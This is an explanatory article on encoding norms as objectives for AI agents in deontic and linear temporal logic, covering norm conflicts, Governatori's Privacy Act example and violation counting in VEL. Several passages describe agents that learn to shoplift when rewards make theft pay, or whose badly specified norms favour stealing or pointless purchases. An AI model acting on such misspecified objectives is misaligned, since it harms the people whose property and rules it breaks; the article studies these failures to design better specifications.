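# Norms as agent objectives in temporal and deontic logic, and how conflicts between them are ranked

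## What does it mean to give an agent norms?

A norm is an explicit rule stating what an agent must do, must not do or may do, such as "pay before you leave the shop" or "return what you borrow". Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, describe moral and social norms as rules that people obey and also expect others to obey. Some researchers in artificial intelligence write such rules in a formal logic and give them to a robot or program as its objectives. The agent then looks for a course of action that breaks as few rules as possible and, if it must break some, breaks the less important ones.

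The work draws on two branches of logic. Deontic logic covers obligation, prohibition and permission, and became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 papers. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, describes what holds always, eventually, at the next step, or until something else happens.

### Rewards and rules

A more familiar way to give an agent an objective is a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent tries to make the total as large as possible, and in reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses an example set in a small shop to show how this can go wrong. An agent with 50 dollars can pick up a trinket, put it down, buy it or leave. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth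 60 to the agent. The penalty is 100 for getting caught shoplifting and 0.1 for each step spent in the shop.

Ignoring the small penalty per step, buying the trinket earns 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it earns, on average, 60 minus 100 times the probability of getting caught. Stealing therefore earns more when that probability is below 30 percent, and an agent trained on these rewards will then learn to steal. If the price rises to 45 dollars, stealing earns more when the probability is below 45 percent. A second agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the first agent's behaviour will learn to steal too.

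A designer could raise the penalty until theft is no longer worthwhile. That would fix the shop example, but the agent would avoid stealing only because of the current prices and probabilities, and a change in either could make theft worthwhile again. Arnold and colleagues suggest stating the ban separately and letting the agent maximise reward only among the behaviours that satisfy its norms as far as possible. In their example, an agent on a nine-square grid can finish at either of two goals. One is easier to reach and may carry the higher reward, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns the route to the other.

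*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives three reasons for making norms explicit. Norms should depend on context, since a rule about whispering applies in a library but not on a football pitch. They should be communicable, because an agent defending itself against blame must be able to cite the norm it followed. And an agent should be able to learn them, possibly from a single spoken instruction, since nobody can supply every relevant norm in advance. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) adds that norms differ between cultures and change over time.

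These arguments rest on how people use norms. They favor rules because people can ask the agent which rule it followed, tell it that the rule was wrong, and replace that rule without changing the others. They do not establish that an agent with rewards must behave worse than an agent with rules.

### Kinds of norm

An obligation requires something, such as returning your friend's car by noon. A prohibition forbids something, such as smoking on the train. A permission allows something, as when a host says you may bring a guest. One operator is enough to define all three. If O p stands for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not", then p is forbidden when O ¬p holds, and permitted when O ¬p does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to Ockham and Leibniz. It also notes that obligation differs from necessity, because whatever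 is necessary is true, but p may be obligatory and still not happen.

Many norms are conditional. For example, "If it rains, close the windows" requires nothing on a dry day. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a conditional norm whose condition is itself a violation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example that you ought to return library books by the due date, but if you do not, you must pay a fine. Such rules cover apology, repair and compensation. They also matter for artificial agents, because a robot that has broken one rule still has to act, and some of its options are worse than others.

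### States, actions and policies

To plan, an agent needs a model of what its actions do. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a robot might be sent to a shop for a watch. A state is a snapshot of the situation, which here records whether the robot is holding the watch, whether it has paid, and whether it is outside. The robot can pick up the watch, pay, or leave. Picking up the watch and leaving always work, but paying works nine times out of ten because the card reader sometimes fails.

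An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions with a list of those available in each state, an initial state, and a transition function T. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and available action, these probabilities add up to 1. If the robot stands in the shop with the unpaid watch and tries to pay, it moves to the state "holding, paid" with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. Most MDPs also include a reward function. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out and instead label each state with the basic facts that are true in it, so that formulas in the logic can refer to those facts.

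A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through. A policy is a rule that gives the next action. For example, the robot's policy could be to pick up the watch if it is not holding it, pay if it is holding the watch and has not paid, and leave if it has paid. This policy depends only on the current state, so if the card reader fails, the robot tries to pay again. Other policies also depend on earlier states and actions.

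Maximising a reward does not always produce the behaviour a norm calls for. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) imagine a care robot that should help a person if, and only if, the person's most recent signal was consent. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state holds no record of the last signal, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow this norm. Yet every reward that depends only on states and actions has an optimal policy of that kind, so maximising such a reward does not make the robot follow the norm.

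The three researchers also tested this case by generating correct behaviour, applying inverse reinforcement learning to it, and letting the resulting agent act. In each of 500 trials, the agent acted wrongly in 30 to 70 percent of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

They grant that adding the person's current wish to the state would remove the difficulty. But they answer that a designer would have to know beforehand which part of the past will matter, and that knowing this comes close to knowing the norm already. The experiment therefore counts against rewards combined with a fixed description of the state, rather than against rewards in general. A temporal norm has the advantage that its formula determines what the agent must remember.

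### Four operators for time

LTL starts from basic facts such as "paid" and joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then). It adds four operators:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

The letter F here means "eventually" and has nothing to do with "forbidden", for which deontic logicians sometimes use the same letter.

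Suppose the robot picks up the watch, pays successfully and leaves. Its trajectory passes through four states:

| Step | holding | paid | outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states, so we assume that the last state repeats forever and the robot stays outside with its watch.

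The norm "never leave the shop with unpaid goods" becomes G ¬(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid), which is true if no row contains the forbidden combination. At steps 0, 1 and 2 the robot is not outside. At step 3 it is outside and holding the watch, but it has paid, so the formula is true. If the robot had walked out with the watch without paying, that step would have made the formula false, and nothing it did later could have made it true again.

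A stricter shop might have the rule that customers may not touch the goods before paying, written ¬holding U paid. Because the robot pays at step 2, the formula requires it to hold nothing at steps 0 and 1. It is already holding the watch at step 1, so the formula is false. Swapping the first two actions would make it true, although the robot would end up in the same place with the same watch.

### When norms conflict

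Two norms conflict when each applies and the agent cannot obey both. Kasenberg and Scheutz take their formal definition from the logician Lou Goble:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Here φ and ψ stand for actions or states, ↔ means "exactly when", and ◇ means "it is possible that". In words, φ and ψ are both obligatory, but they are not possible together. Similarly, three or more norms conflict when each applies but the agent cannot obey them all, even if it could obey any two together.

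Sometimes the norms contradict each other outright. If one manager tells a porter to keep the door open at all times and another tells him to shut it at noon, he cannot obey both under any circumstances. Anyone can find the conflict from the two rules alone. In standard deontic logic, one such contradiction makes everything obligatory.

More often, the rules are compatible, but a particular situation makes it impossible to follow them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most deontic logics designed to tolerate conflict have concentrated on contradictions between the rules themselves and neglected these contingent cases. In one of its examples, a person has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but their child starts to choke. On almost any other day, the person could keep the promise and also look after the child.

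In a demonstration by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, a user sends a robot to a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. One rule requires the robot to leave the store holding both items, and another forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought. The rules conflict because the robot has enough money for only one item. With a few more dollars, it could follow both rules as they are.

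Events can also create a conflict between norms and later remove it. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep the rooms clean and avoid damage to itself. A puddle on the floor makes these norms conflict, since vacuuming it up would damage the robot, but the conflict ends when the puddle evaporates within a few steps. Broken glass stays on the floor and can injure a person who walks in, so avoiding damage to the robot also conflicts with a third norm, against letting people come to harm.

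Even a single norm can be impossible for an agent to satisfy fully. The same robot cannot keep every room clean at every moment, because a person keeps making new messes and the robot has to stop and recharge. This is not a norm conflict, since only one norm is involved, but as in a conflict, some violation is certain and only its extent can vary.

When outcomes are partly random, whether norms can be satisfied together also depends on the point in time. Suppose the watch-buying robot has a second norm, to be outside with the watch at step 3. At the start it can satisfy both norms, and it will do so with probability 0.9. If the card reader fails at the first attempt, the norms conflict from then on, even though the rules were consistent and the robot made no mistake. The robot can either leave on time with a watch it hasn't paid for or stay and miss the deadline.

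Suppose the robot in the store with the glasses and the watch understands both of its rules exactly, and picks whichever policy gives the highest probability of obeying them both. That probability is zero whatever the robot does, so buying the watch and leaving the glasses behind scores no better than stealing both. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that planning methods that aim only at full satisfaction give every policy the same score when full satisfaction is impossible. To guide action, each norm therefore needs a meaning precise enough to determine which trajectories break it, and the set needs a rule for conflicts, such as weights that let the agent trade one violation against another or priorities that forbid the trade.

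## How are obligations and prohibitions written in temporal logic?

The simplest norms need only one temporal operator. A prohibition on p, such as a shop's rule against leaving with unpaid goods, is written G ¬p. Obligations come in two types. An achievement obligation, such as "Return the car", requires the agent to make p true at least once, so it is written F p. A maintenance obligation, such as "Keep your seat belt on", requires p to stay true for as long as the obligation is in force, so it is written G p. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, treats prohibitions as maintenance obligations too, since a person who must not smoke has to keep "smoking" false the whole time.

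A conditional norm such as "If it rains, close the windows" becomes G(rain → closed). The G is necessary because rain → closed on its own concerns only the first step. If the agent may respond later, an F goes inside the brackets, as in G(borrowed → F returned) for "return what you borrow". This formula sets no deadline, so it is false only if the borrower never returns the item, and nobody can observe that at any particular time.

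A usable norm often needs a deadline. If the deadline is a fixed number of steps away, nested X operators are enough. For example, X X X (outside ∧ holding) requires the robot to be outside with the watch at step 3. If an event sets the deadline, the formula can use U. For example, G(borrowed → (¬due U returned)) requires the borrower to return the book by the due date after each loan.

The formula p U q requires q to hold eventually. The stricter shop's rule, ¬holding U paid, therefore requires every customer to pay, so someone who looks around, touches nothing and leaves has broken it. The "weak until" operator W removes this requirement. The formula p W q is short for (p U q) ∨ G p, where ∨ means "or", so p must hold until q does, or forever if q never does. The shop's rule should be ¬holding W paid.

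Rules of this kind now appear in work on software agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying what agents built on large language models may do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses five norms that each require approval, consent or confirmation before a risky type of action: destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. The logic in that study has a past operator, but plain LTL can approximate the norm on destroying data with ¬destructive W approved. One approval would then cover every later deletion, however, and the study notes that a precise rule must tie the approval to a specific object and time window.

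### Writing the violation instead

A norm can also be written as a formula that describes its violation. G ¬p is false exactly when F p is true, so F(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid) is true of exactly the trajectories that break the shop's rule. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calls such a formula a violation specification, and its learning agent receives a penalty whenever one comes true. The paper uses a version of LTL for finite trajectories and gives four forms of violation specification. In the table, α is what the norm requires, β is the condition that triggers the norm, and δ is the deadline.

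| Norm | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | Whenever β holds, α must hold at the same step | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance obligation | After β, α must hold at every step until δ | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement obligation | After β, α must happen before δ | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |
| Permission as an exception | α is obligatory when β₁ holds, but the agent may omit it when β₂ holds too | F(¬α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) |

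A maintenance obligation might require a driver to wear a seat belt from starting the engine until the car stops. The violation is F(start ∧ (¬stopped U ¬belt)): the driver starts the engine, and the belt is off at some step without the car having stopped at an earlier step since the start.

The other examples come from a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Once he leaves home, he must reach the market before sunset, which is an achievement obligation. He violates this obligation if F(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)) is true. Suppose he leaves home at step 0 and the sun sets at step 5. If he reaches the market at step 4, the formula is false, because "not at the market" stops being true before sunset. If he arrives at step 5, the formula is true and he is late. Under the library formula, ¬due U returned, a book returned on the due date is on time. Anyone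 who writes a deadline in LTL therefore has to decide whether finishing exactly at the deadline counts as on time.

The merchant must also stay out of dangerous areas, and he violates this prohibition if F at_danger is true. If he enters one and bandits attack him, he must hand over his goods. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and he violates it if F(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) is true. A merchant who enters a dangerous area and hands over his goods when attacked has broken the prohibition but met the contrary-to-duty obligation, and the two formulas represent this correctly without special constructs.

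Unlike an obligation or a prohibition, a permission cannot be violated. The merchant must not cut wood, so F(at_tree ∧ extract) is a violation, but he may cut wood if he has none. This exception is written F(at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood ∧ extract), and in the learning system it cancels the penalty for the violation. The system has to cancel penalties step by step, because if the merchant cuts one tree with permission and a second without it, both formulas are true of the whole trajectory even though he has broken the rule once. A designer who knows the exception in advance can also build it into the prohibition, as F(at_tree ∧ has_wood ∧ extract).

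A violation specification is the negation of a rule for compliance, so it adds no expressive power, but it avoids a problem with rewarding compliance. A conditional norm counts as obeyed at every step where its condition is false, so an agent rewarded for compliance would earn the reward even when the norm did not apply. Neufeld and colleagues point out that such an agent could prolong its run to collect more of these rewards. Penalties for violations give an agent no reason to do so.

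### Obligation as "otherwise there is a violation"

The idea of starting from violations goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in the 1950s to define obligation in terms of necessity:

O p = □(¬p → s)

Here □ means "necessarily" and s means "some norm has been violated". So p is obligatory if, necessarily, p is true or there is a violation. It follows that p is forbidden when □(p → s), and permitted when p can be true without any violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson first interpreted s as a sanction or liability to one. Stig Kanger independently reached an equivalent definition, O p = □(d → p), where d means that all norms are met.

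Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, describes a 1967 version in which Anderson kept the idea but changed the meaning of "if, then". The original definition makes every necessary truth obligatory, because if p cannot be false, then "if p is false, there is a violation" holds trivially. The 1967 version uses relevant implication, which requires a connection between the condition and the conclusion.

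Anderson also assumed that it is possible for no norm to be violated, which rules out contradictory obligations. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, either one would lead to a violation, so a violation would be unavoidable. The original reduction is therefore poorly suited to an agent whose norms conflict. Even without the assumption, s cannot rank the options when each one breaks some norm, because it is true of all of them.

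Later researchers gave each norm its own violation symbol. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, write that this change made contrary-to-duty obligations manageable and helped make it possible to rank violations when every option involves one. They also show that one symbol per norm is not enough for a duty that recurs, such as paying rent. An earlier definition of obligations with deadlines ruled out any violation once the agent had done the required act, so it could not represent a tenant who pays in one month and not in another. Mellema and Dignum label each violation with the norm, the agent, the time the duty began and the time the agent broke it, so two missed months count as two violations. A limitation of their system is that a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until he has paid for May or the May deadline has passed.

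Philosophers also worry that if s means that someone has violated an obligation, the definition of obligation already contains the idea of obligation and cannot explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the reduction is useful as formal machinery either way. A programmer can stipulate what counts as a violation. Neufeld and colleagues go further than Anderson by dropping O and □ and keeping only the description of the violation. No formula in their system means "this is obligatory", and there is a dispute about LTL over whether that is a loss.

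### Governatori's Privacy Act

The dispute matters for planners such as Kasenberg and Scheutz's, which takes an agent's moral and social norms directly as LTL formulas. In "Thou Shalt is not You Will", Governatori doubts that LTL is suited to this. A norm sets out what is legal, and people can break it without making the system of norms inconsistent. But the formula G ¬p states that p never happens, so it is false if p occurs.

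His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order.
- Section 2 makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before accessing it.
- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information without looking at it. Section 2 excuses the illegal collection of personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it. It therefore had no permission to collect medical information either, and has broken Section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.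 He adds that only a ruling by a court or a similar authority could settle the matter.

To formalise the Act, let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it before accessing it, C for having a court order, and D for collecting medical information. Governatori writes "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. Permission is defined as usual as the absence of a ban, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A.

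Section 2 causes trouble at once. It applies when A is forbidden and the company does A anyway, which would be G ¬A ∧ A. This can never be true, because G ¬A rules out A. As soon as the company breaks the ban, the formula for the ban is false, and the defence has nothing left to refer to. Governatori solves this with a new operator, ⊗, for violations that the agent can make good. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens at some step and B happens at that step or later. The whole Act then becomes:

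- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

In the company's trajectory, the company never has a court order, does A and D at step 1, and does B at step 2. N1 is true because B makes up for A. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because its condition, that A never happens, is false. N4 is true because both A and D happen. The trajectory satisfies all four formulas even though the company has broken the law.

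The error lies in N3, which should mean "if collecting personal information (A) is forbidden, then collecting medical information (D) is forbidden" but means "if A never happens, then D never happens". When the company illegally collects personal information, the condition becomes false, so the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies.

Governatori grants that his example shows only that one formalisation fails, not that LTL cannot represent the Act. He shows that standard deontic logic has the same problem, and he conjectures that it affects any logic in which an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one acceptable state. If an agent compensates for a violation, the resulting state is still acceptable, so the violation itself counts as permitted.

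### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that the fault lies with the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so N2 and N4 were bound to go wrong. They propose to leave permission out and to describe directly which trajectories comply with the Act:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
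- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

They claim that every trajectory satisfies exactly one of these formulas, and checking the cases confirms it. A collection is unauthorised here if there is no court order at that step. A trajectory is violating if it contains an unauthorised collection of medical information, or an unauthorised collection of personal information with no destruction at that step or later. Every other trajectory has no unauthorised collection of medical information, and each unauthorised collection of personal information has a destruction at that step or later. Such a trajectory is fully compliant if it has no unauthorised collections of personal information, and weakly compliant if it has at least one.

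The next table applies both sets of formulas to five trajectories. The last column agrees with the Act in every row.

| What the company does | N1–N4 | The three formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No order, collects nothing | All true | Fully compliant |
| No order, collects personal information, destroys it | N4 false | Weakly compliant |
| No order, collects personal information, keeps it | N1 and N4 false | Violating |
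| No order, collects both kinds, destroys the personal information | All true | Violating |
| Order in force throughout, collects nothing | N2 false | Fully compliant |

Under N1–N4, the company in the fourth row thus wrongly counts as compliant, and a company that obtains a court order but decides not to use it wrongly counts as violating the norms. The company in the second row also wrongly counts as violating them, because it did not collect medical information as well. Governatori noticed that N3 and N4 together make F A and F D equivalent, but considered this harmless for his purpose.

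The three formulas also have weaknesses, though these are easier to repair. C must mean that a court order is in force, not that a court issues one at that step, or a company that acts on yesterday's order would count as violating the norm. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction. They also suggest replacing B with a formula for "nobody reads the data until it is destroyed". A single B makes up for every earlier A, so a company could collect a thousand people's records, destroy one, and still comply. To prevent this, the norm would have to refer to individual records.

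### What remains in dispute

The reply works because it replaces "collection is permitted" with the one fact that makes it permitted, the court order. Suppose the legislature amends Section 1 so that a company may also collect personal information with the person's consent, E. Section 3 can stay as it is. It refers to permission in general, so a company with consent may now collect medical information too. But C appears six times in the three LTL formulas, and each one has to become C ∨ E. Missing the one in G(¬C → ¬D) would leave in place a ban that the amended Act had lifted.

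If the programmer defines "allowed" as an abbreviation for C and uses it throughout, a new ground for permission requires changing only that definition. But LTL does not supply the definition, so someone has to read the Act, work out when its sections and exceptions together permit an action, and write down the result.

Governatori anticipated an answer of this kind. He accepts that one could list the trajectories that break no norm and write formulas to fit them, but he considers this useless because people would already have done the legal reasoning, and a system checked against formulas derived from its own trajectories would always pass. Only the first objection applies to Alechina and colleagues, who started from a classification that a person had worked out from the Act. They did not derive their formulas from any particular company's behaviour, so a company can fail the check, and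 the result is informative.

Translating norms into LTL therefore takes work and risks mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) argues that LTL in general suits plain safety constraints, but that translating a system of legal or ethical norms by hand invites human error. Even short formulas can be wrong. The merchant's sunset rule, F(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)), also counts a violation if he is at home after dark, because the deadline has already arrived. Adding ¬sundown to the condition at_home would correct this.

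Both sides accept that LTL formulas can sort trajectories into those that comply and those that do not, but they disagree about whether this amounts to representing the norms. Governatori holds that a formalism for real laws must include permissions in their own right, because other norms refer to them. Alechina and colleagues regard the norms as specified once the formulas classify every trajectory correctly. Neufeld and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, but that LTL can represent norms implicitly through the conditions for obeying or violating them. They call the first of these claims well known and cite Governatori for it, although he says his paper establishes less.

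An implicit representation in LTL does not distinguish a permission from the absence of a rule. For example, one museum may have no rule about photographs while another has a rule that visitors may take them. Taking a photograph breaks no rule in either museum, so both have the same LTL formulas. The difference appears only when the norms change. If both museums later ban cameras, the ban conflicts with an existing permission only in the second. A planner that only has to avoid violating a fixed set of norms can therefore treat the museums alike. But an agent that has to take in new norms, or explain that it had permission, needs a record of the permission, which logics with explicit deontic operators provide.

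## What changes when a norm can refer to objects?

An LTL formula contains only whole facts such as "holding" or "paid", so it can't refer to individual objects. This is why, in the Privacy Act example, destroying one person's record made up for collecting a thousand. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) uses violation enumeration language (VEL), which extends LTL with objects and a way of counting how many of them a violation involves. A norm in VEL can refer separately to each record, or each item in a shop.

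### A world made of objects

VEL needs an environment whose states describe individual objects. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) introduced such a model, the relational MDP, in *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*. The designer describes classes of objects. In the strategy game Freecraft, for example, a peasant has one of four tasks and one of three levels of health, which gives 12 states. The designer also specifies, once for the whole class, how a peasant's state changes at each step. Each world then lists its objects, perhaps two peasants in one and nine in another. The same class description covers both worlds, but the larger one still has many states, since nine peasants have 12⁹, or about five billion, joint states.

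*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) uses a similar model for a taxi on a grid. All 26 walls belong to one class, so once the agent learns what happens when the taxi drives into one wall, it can predict what happens at the others.

In the shop example from Kasenberg and colleagues, the glasses and the watch are two objects of the class "item for sale". A state consists of the state of each object, plus facts that belong to no object, such as whether the robot is still in the store. The robot can leave the store, and for either item o it can perform pickup(o), putdown(o) and buy(o). It must pick up an item before buying it. All actions are deterministic.

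Predicates replace the propositions of LTL. A predicate is a statement with a gap for one or more objects, so holding(o) is true or false only once o stands for a particular item. Each action is also a predicate, which is true at the step when the robot performs it.

### Variables and violation cost

A VEL formula can name an object, as in G ¬holding(watch), or use a variable. The writer of the norm chooses one of three ways to treat the variable. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, explain how each translates back into LTL. In a shop that sells only glasses and a watch, the translations are:

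| Variable | VEL formula | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| For all | ∀o.F(leave ∧ holding(o)) | One norm: F(leave ∧ holding(glasses)) ∧ F(leave ∧ holding(watch)) |
| There exists | ∃o.F(leave ∧ holding(o)) | One norm: F(leave ∧ holding(glasses)) ∨ F(leave ∧ holding(watch)) |
| Costly | ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)) | Two norms: F(leave ∧ holding(glasses)), and F(leave ∧ holding(watch)) |

The ∀ norm requires the robot to leave with both items, and the ∃ norm requires it to leave with at least one. The costly variable, written in angle brackets, produces a separate norm for each item, all with the same weight and priority.

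A binding assigns an object to each variable, such as o = watch. The violation cost of a trajectory under a norm is the number of bindings of the costly variables for which the formula fails. For a norm ⟨x₁, …, xₖ⟩.φ and a trajectory τ:

cost(τ) = the number of tuples (o₁, …, oₖ) for which φ(o₁, …, oₖ) is false on τ

A norm without costly variables is either true or false of the whole trajectory, so it costs 0 or 1.

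If a norm has several costly variables, the cost counts combinations of objects. Imagine an office robot that must not show confidential files to visitors, but shows the same two files to each of three visitors. The cost depends on which variables the designer made costly:

| Norm | What adds to the cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨f, v⟩.G ¬shows(f, v) | Each pair of a file and a visitor who saw it | 6 |
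| ⟨v⟩.∀f.G ¬shows(f, v) | Each visitor who saw a file | 3 |
| ⟨f⟩.∀v.G ¬shows(f, v) | Each file that a visitor saw | 2 |
| ∀f.∀v.G ¬shows(f, v) | Any disclosure at all | 1 |

All four norms forbid the same behaviour, and a robot that shows nobody a file has a cost of 0 under each. The choice between them matters only when the robot will break the norm to some extent.

### Money for one item

The robot that can afford only one of the two items has a norm against theft and a norm about fetching:

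- Theft: ⟨o⟩.G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- Fetching: ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o))

Say it picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. As it leaves, it is holding the glasses, which it has bought, and is not holding the watch. The theft formula is true for both items, so the cost is 0. The fetching formula is true for the glasses and false for the watch, so the cost is 1. The same check for the other options gives:

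| What the robot does | Thefts | Items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys one item | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one item and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both items | 2 | 0 |

Two of these options can be ruled out without ranking the norms. Buying one item is better than leaving with nothing, because fewer items are missing and neither option involves theft. Buying one and stealing the other is better than stealing both, because the robot steals fewer items and brings back both either way. The choice between the remaining options, one missing item or one theft, depends on how the norms rank. Kasenberg and colleagues rank the theft norm higher, so their robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. It could equally have bought the watch, since that would also leave one item missing and involve no theft.

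The next table is not from their paper. It is a calculation from their definitions, with ∀o in place of ⟨o⟩ in both norms:

| What the robot does | Theft norm | Fetching norm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one item | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one item and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both items | 1 | 0 |

Buying one item now ties with leaving with nothing, so the robot has no reason to fulfill the part of its duty it can. Stealing one item and buying the other ties with stealing both, so a robot that is going to steal has no reason to steal only one. Ranking the norms cannot break either tie, because the tied options violate each norm to the same degree.

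An ordinary tie-breaker would make the robot behave worse. Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) mention that a designer can add a small penalty for each action, ranked below all the norms, so that the agent prefers shorter trajectories. With the ∀ norms and this penalty, the robot would leave with nothing, because that takes one action and buying an item takes three. If the fetching norm ranked above the norm against theft, the robot would steal both items in three actions, because paying for one of them would add a fourth.

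If the theft norm ranks above the fetching norm and the robot can avoid stealing, only the costly variable in the fetching norm affects what the robot does. The costly variable in the theft norm matters when some theft will happen anyway. Suppose a third norm, ranked above both, requires the robot to bring back medicine it cannot afford. Under the ∀ version of the theft norm, stealing the medicine already incurs the maximum cost of 1. Further thefts add nothing, so the robot also takes the glasses and the watch to satisfy the fetching norm, paying for at most one of them. With the costly variable, each further theft adds 1, so the robot steals the medicine, buys either the glasses or the watch, and leaves the other behind.

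Planning researchers counted violations this way before VEL. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) describe an extension of PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions, that lets users state preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. In one example, the user wants every tourist to visit Paris. If "forall" is inside the preference, there is one violation however many tourists miss Paris, but if it is outside, each tourist has a separate preference and each one who misses Paris adds a violation.

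### When the number of objects is unknown

A designer often writes a norm before knowing which objects the agent will meet. In plain LTL, the designer would have to write a separate theft formula for each item on sale and add one whenever the shop stocked something new. A norm with a variable covers whatever the shop sells. The ∀ version does too, but it becomes less useful as the number of objects grows, because a single impossible case makes the whole norm impossible to satisfy. If a robot has to fetch 40 items and one is sold out, the ∀ norm gives it no reason to bring the other 39. With a costly variable, bringing 39 items has a violation cost of 1, while bringing none has a violation cost of 40.

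The same change repairs the Privacy Act formula. Let r stand for a record:

⟨r⟩.G((collected(r) ∧ ¬order) → F destroyed(r))

A company that collects a thousand records without a court order and destroys one record now has a violation cost of 999. Each further record it destroys lowers the cost by 1. If r were a "for all" variable, destroying 999 records would score no better than destroying none.

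Rewards can also add up over objects. Guestrin and colleagues give the Freecraft agent a reward of 10 for each dead enemy, so the total scales with the number of enemies in the scenario.

The planner, however, needs the list of objects by the time it plans, because it turns each binding into a separate norm. Two norms about n items become 2n norms, and the planner has to record whether the robot has broken or met each one. That allows up to 2²ⁿ combinations, which is 16 for two items but about a million for ten. Kasenberg and Scheutz had already warned that their planner, whose norms could not refer to objects, needed time and memory exponential in the number of norms. In *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, Baier and McIlraith translate a goal with variables into a single automaton that takes objects as parameters, so they don't need a separate formula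 for each object. But their method is for classical planning, where the outcomes of actions are certain.

The designer also has to specify which objects the norm covers. The fetching norm applies to everything on sale, which works only because the shop sells just the two things the user wants. In a shop with 500 items, a robot sent for two of them would incur a cost of 498 even if it brought back both, so it would have a reason to buy as many of the others as it could afford. A safer norm is ⟨o⟩.(wanted(o) → F(leave ∧ holding(o))), which is true of every unwanted item, so those items add no cost.

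### What a count leaves out

Because all bindings of a costly variable have the same weight and priority, stealing a diamond ring is penalized as heavily as stealing a pencil. The designer can split the norm in two, with one formula for valuable items and another for the rest, and give the first a larger weight. But if the seriousness of a theft depends on the exact price, the designer needs a separate norm for every price. A reward in a relational MDP can depend on the state of each object, so a designer could set the penalty for a theft equal to the item's price.

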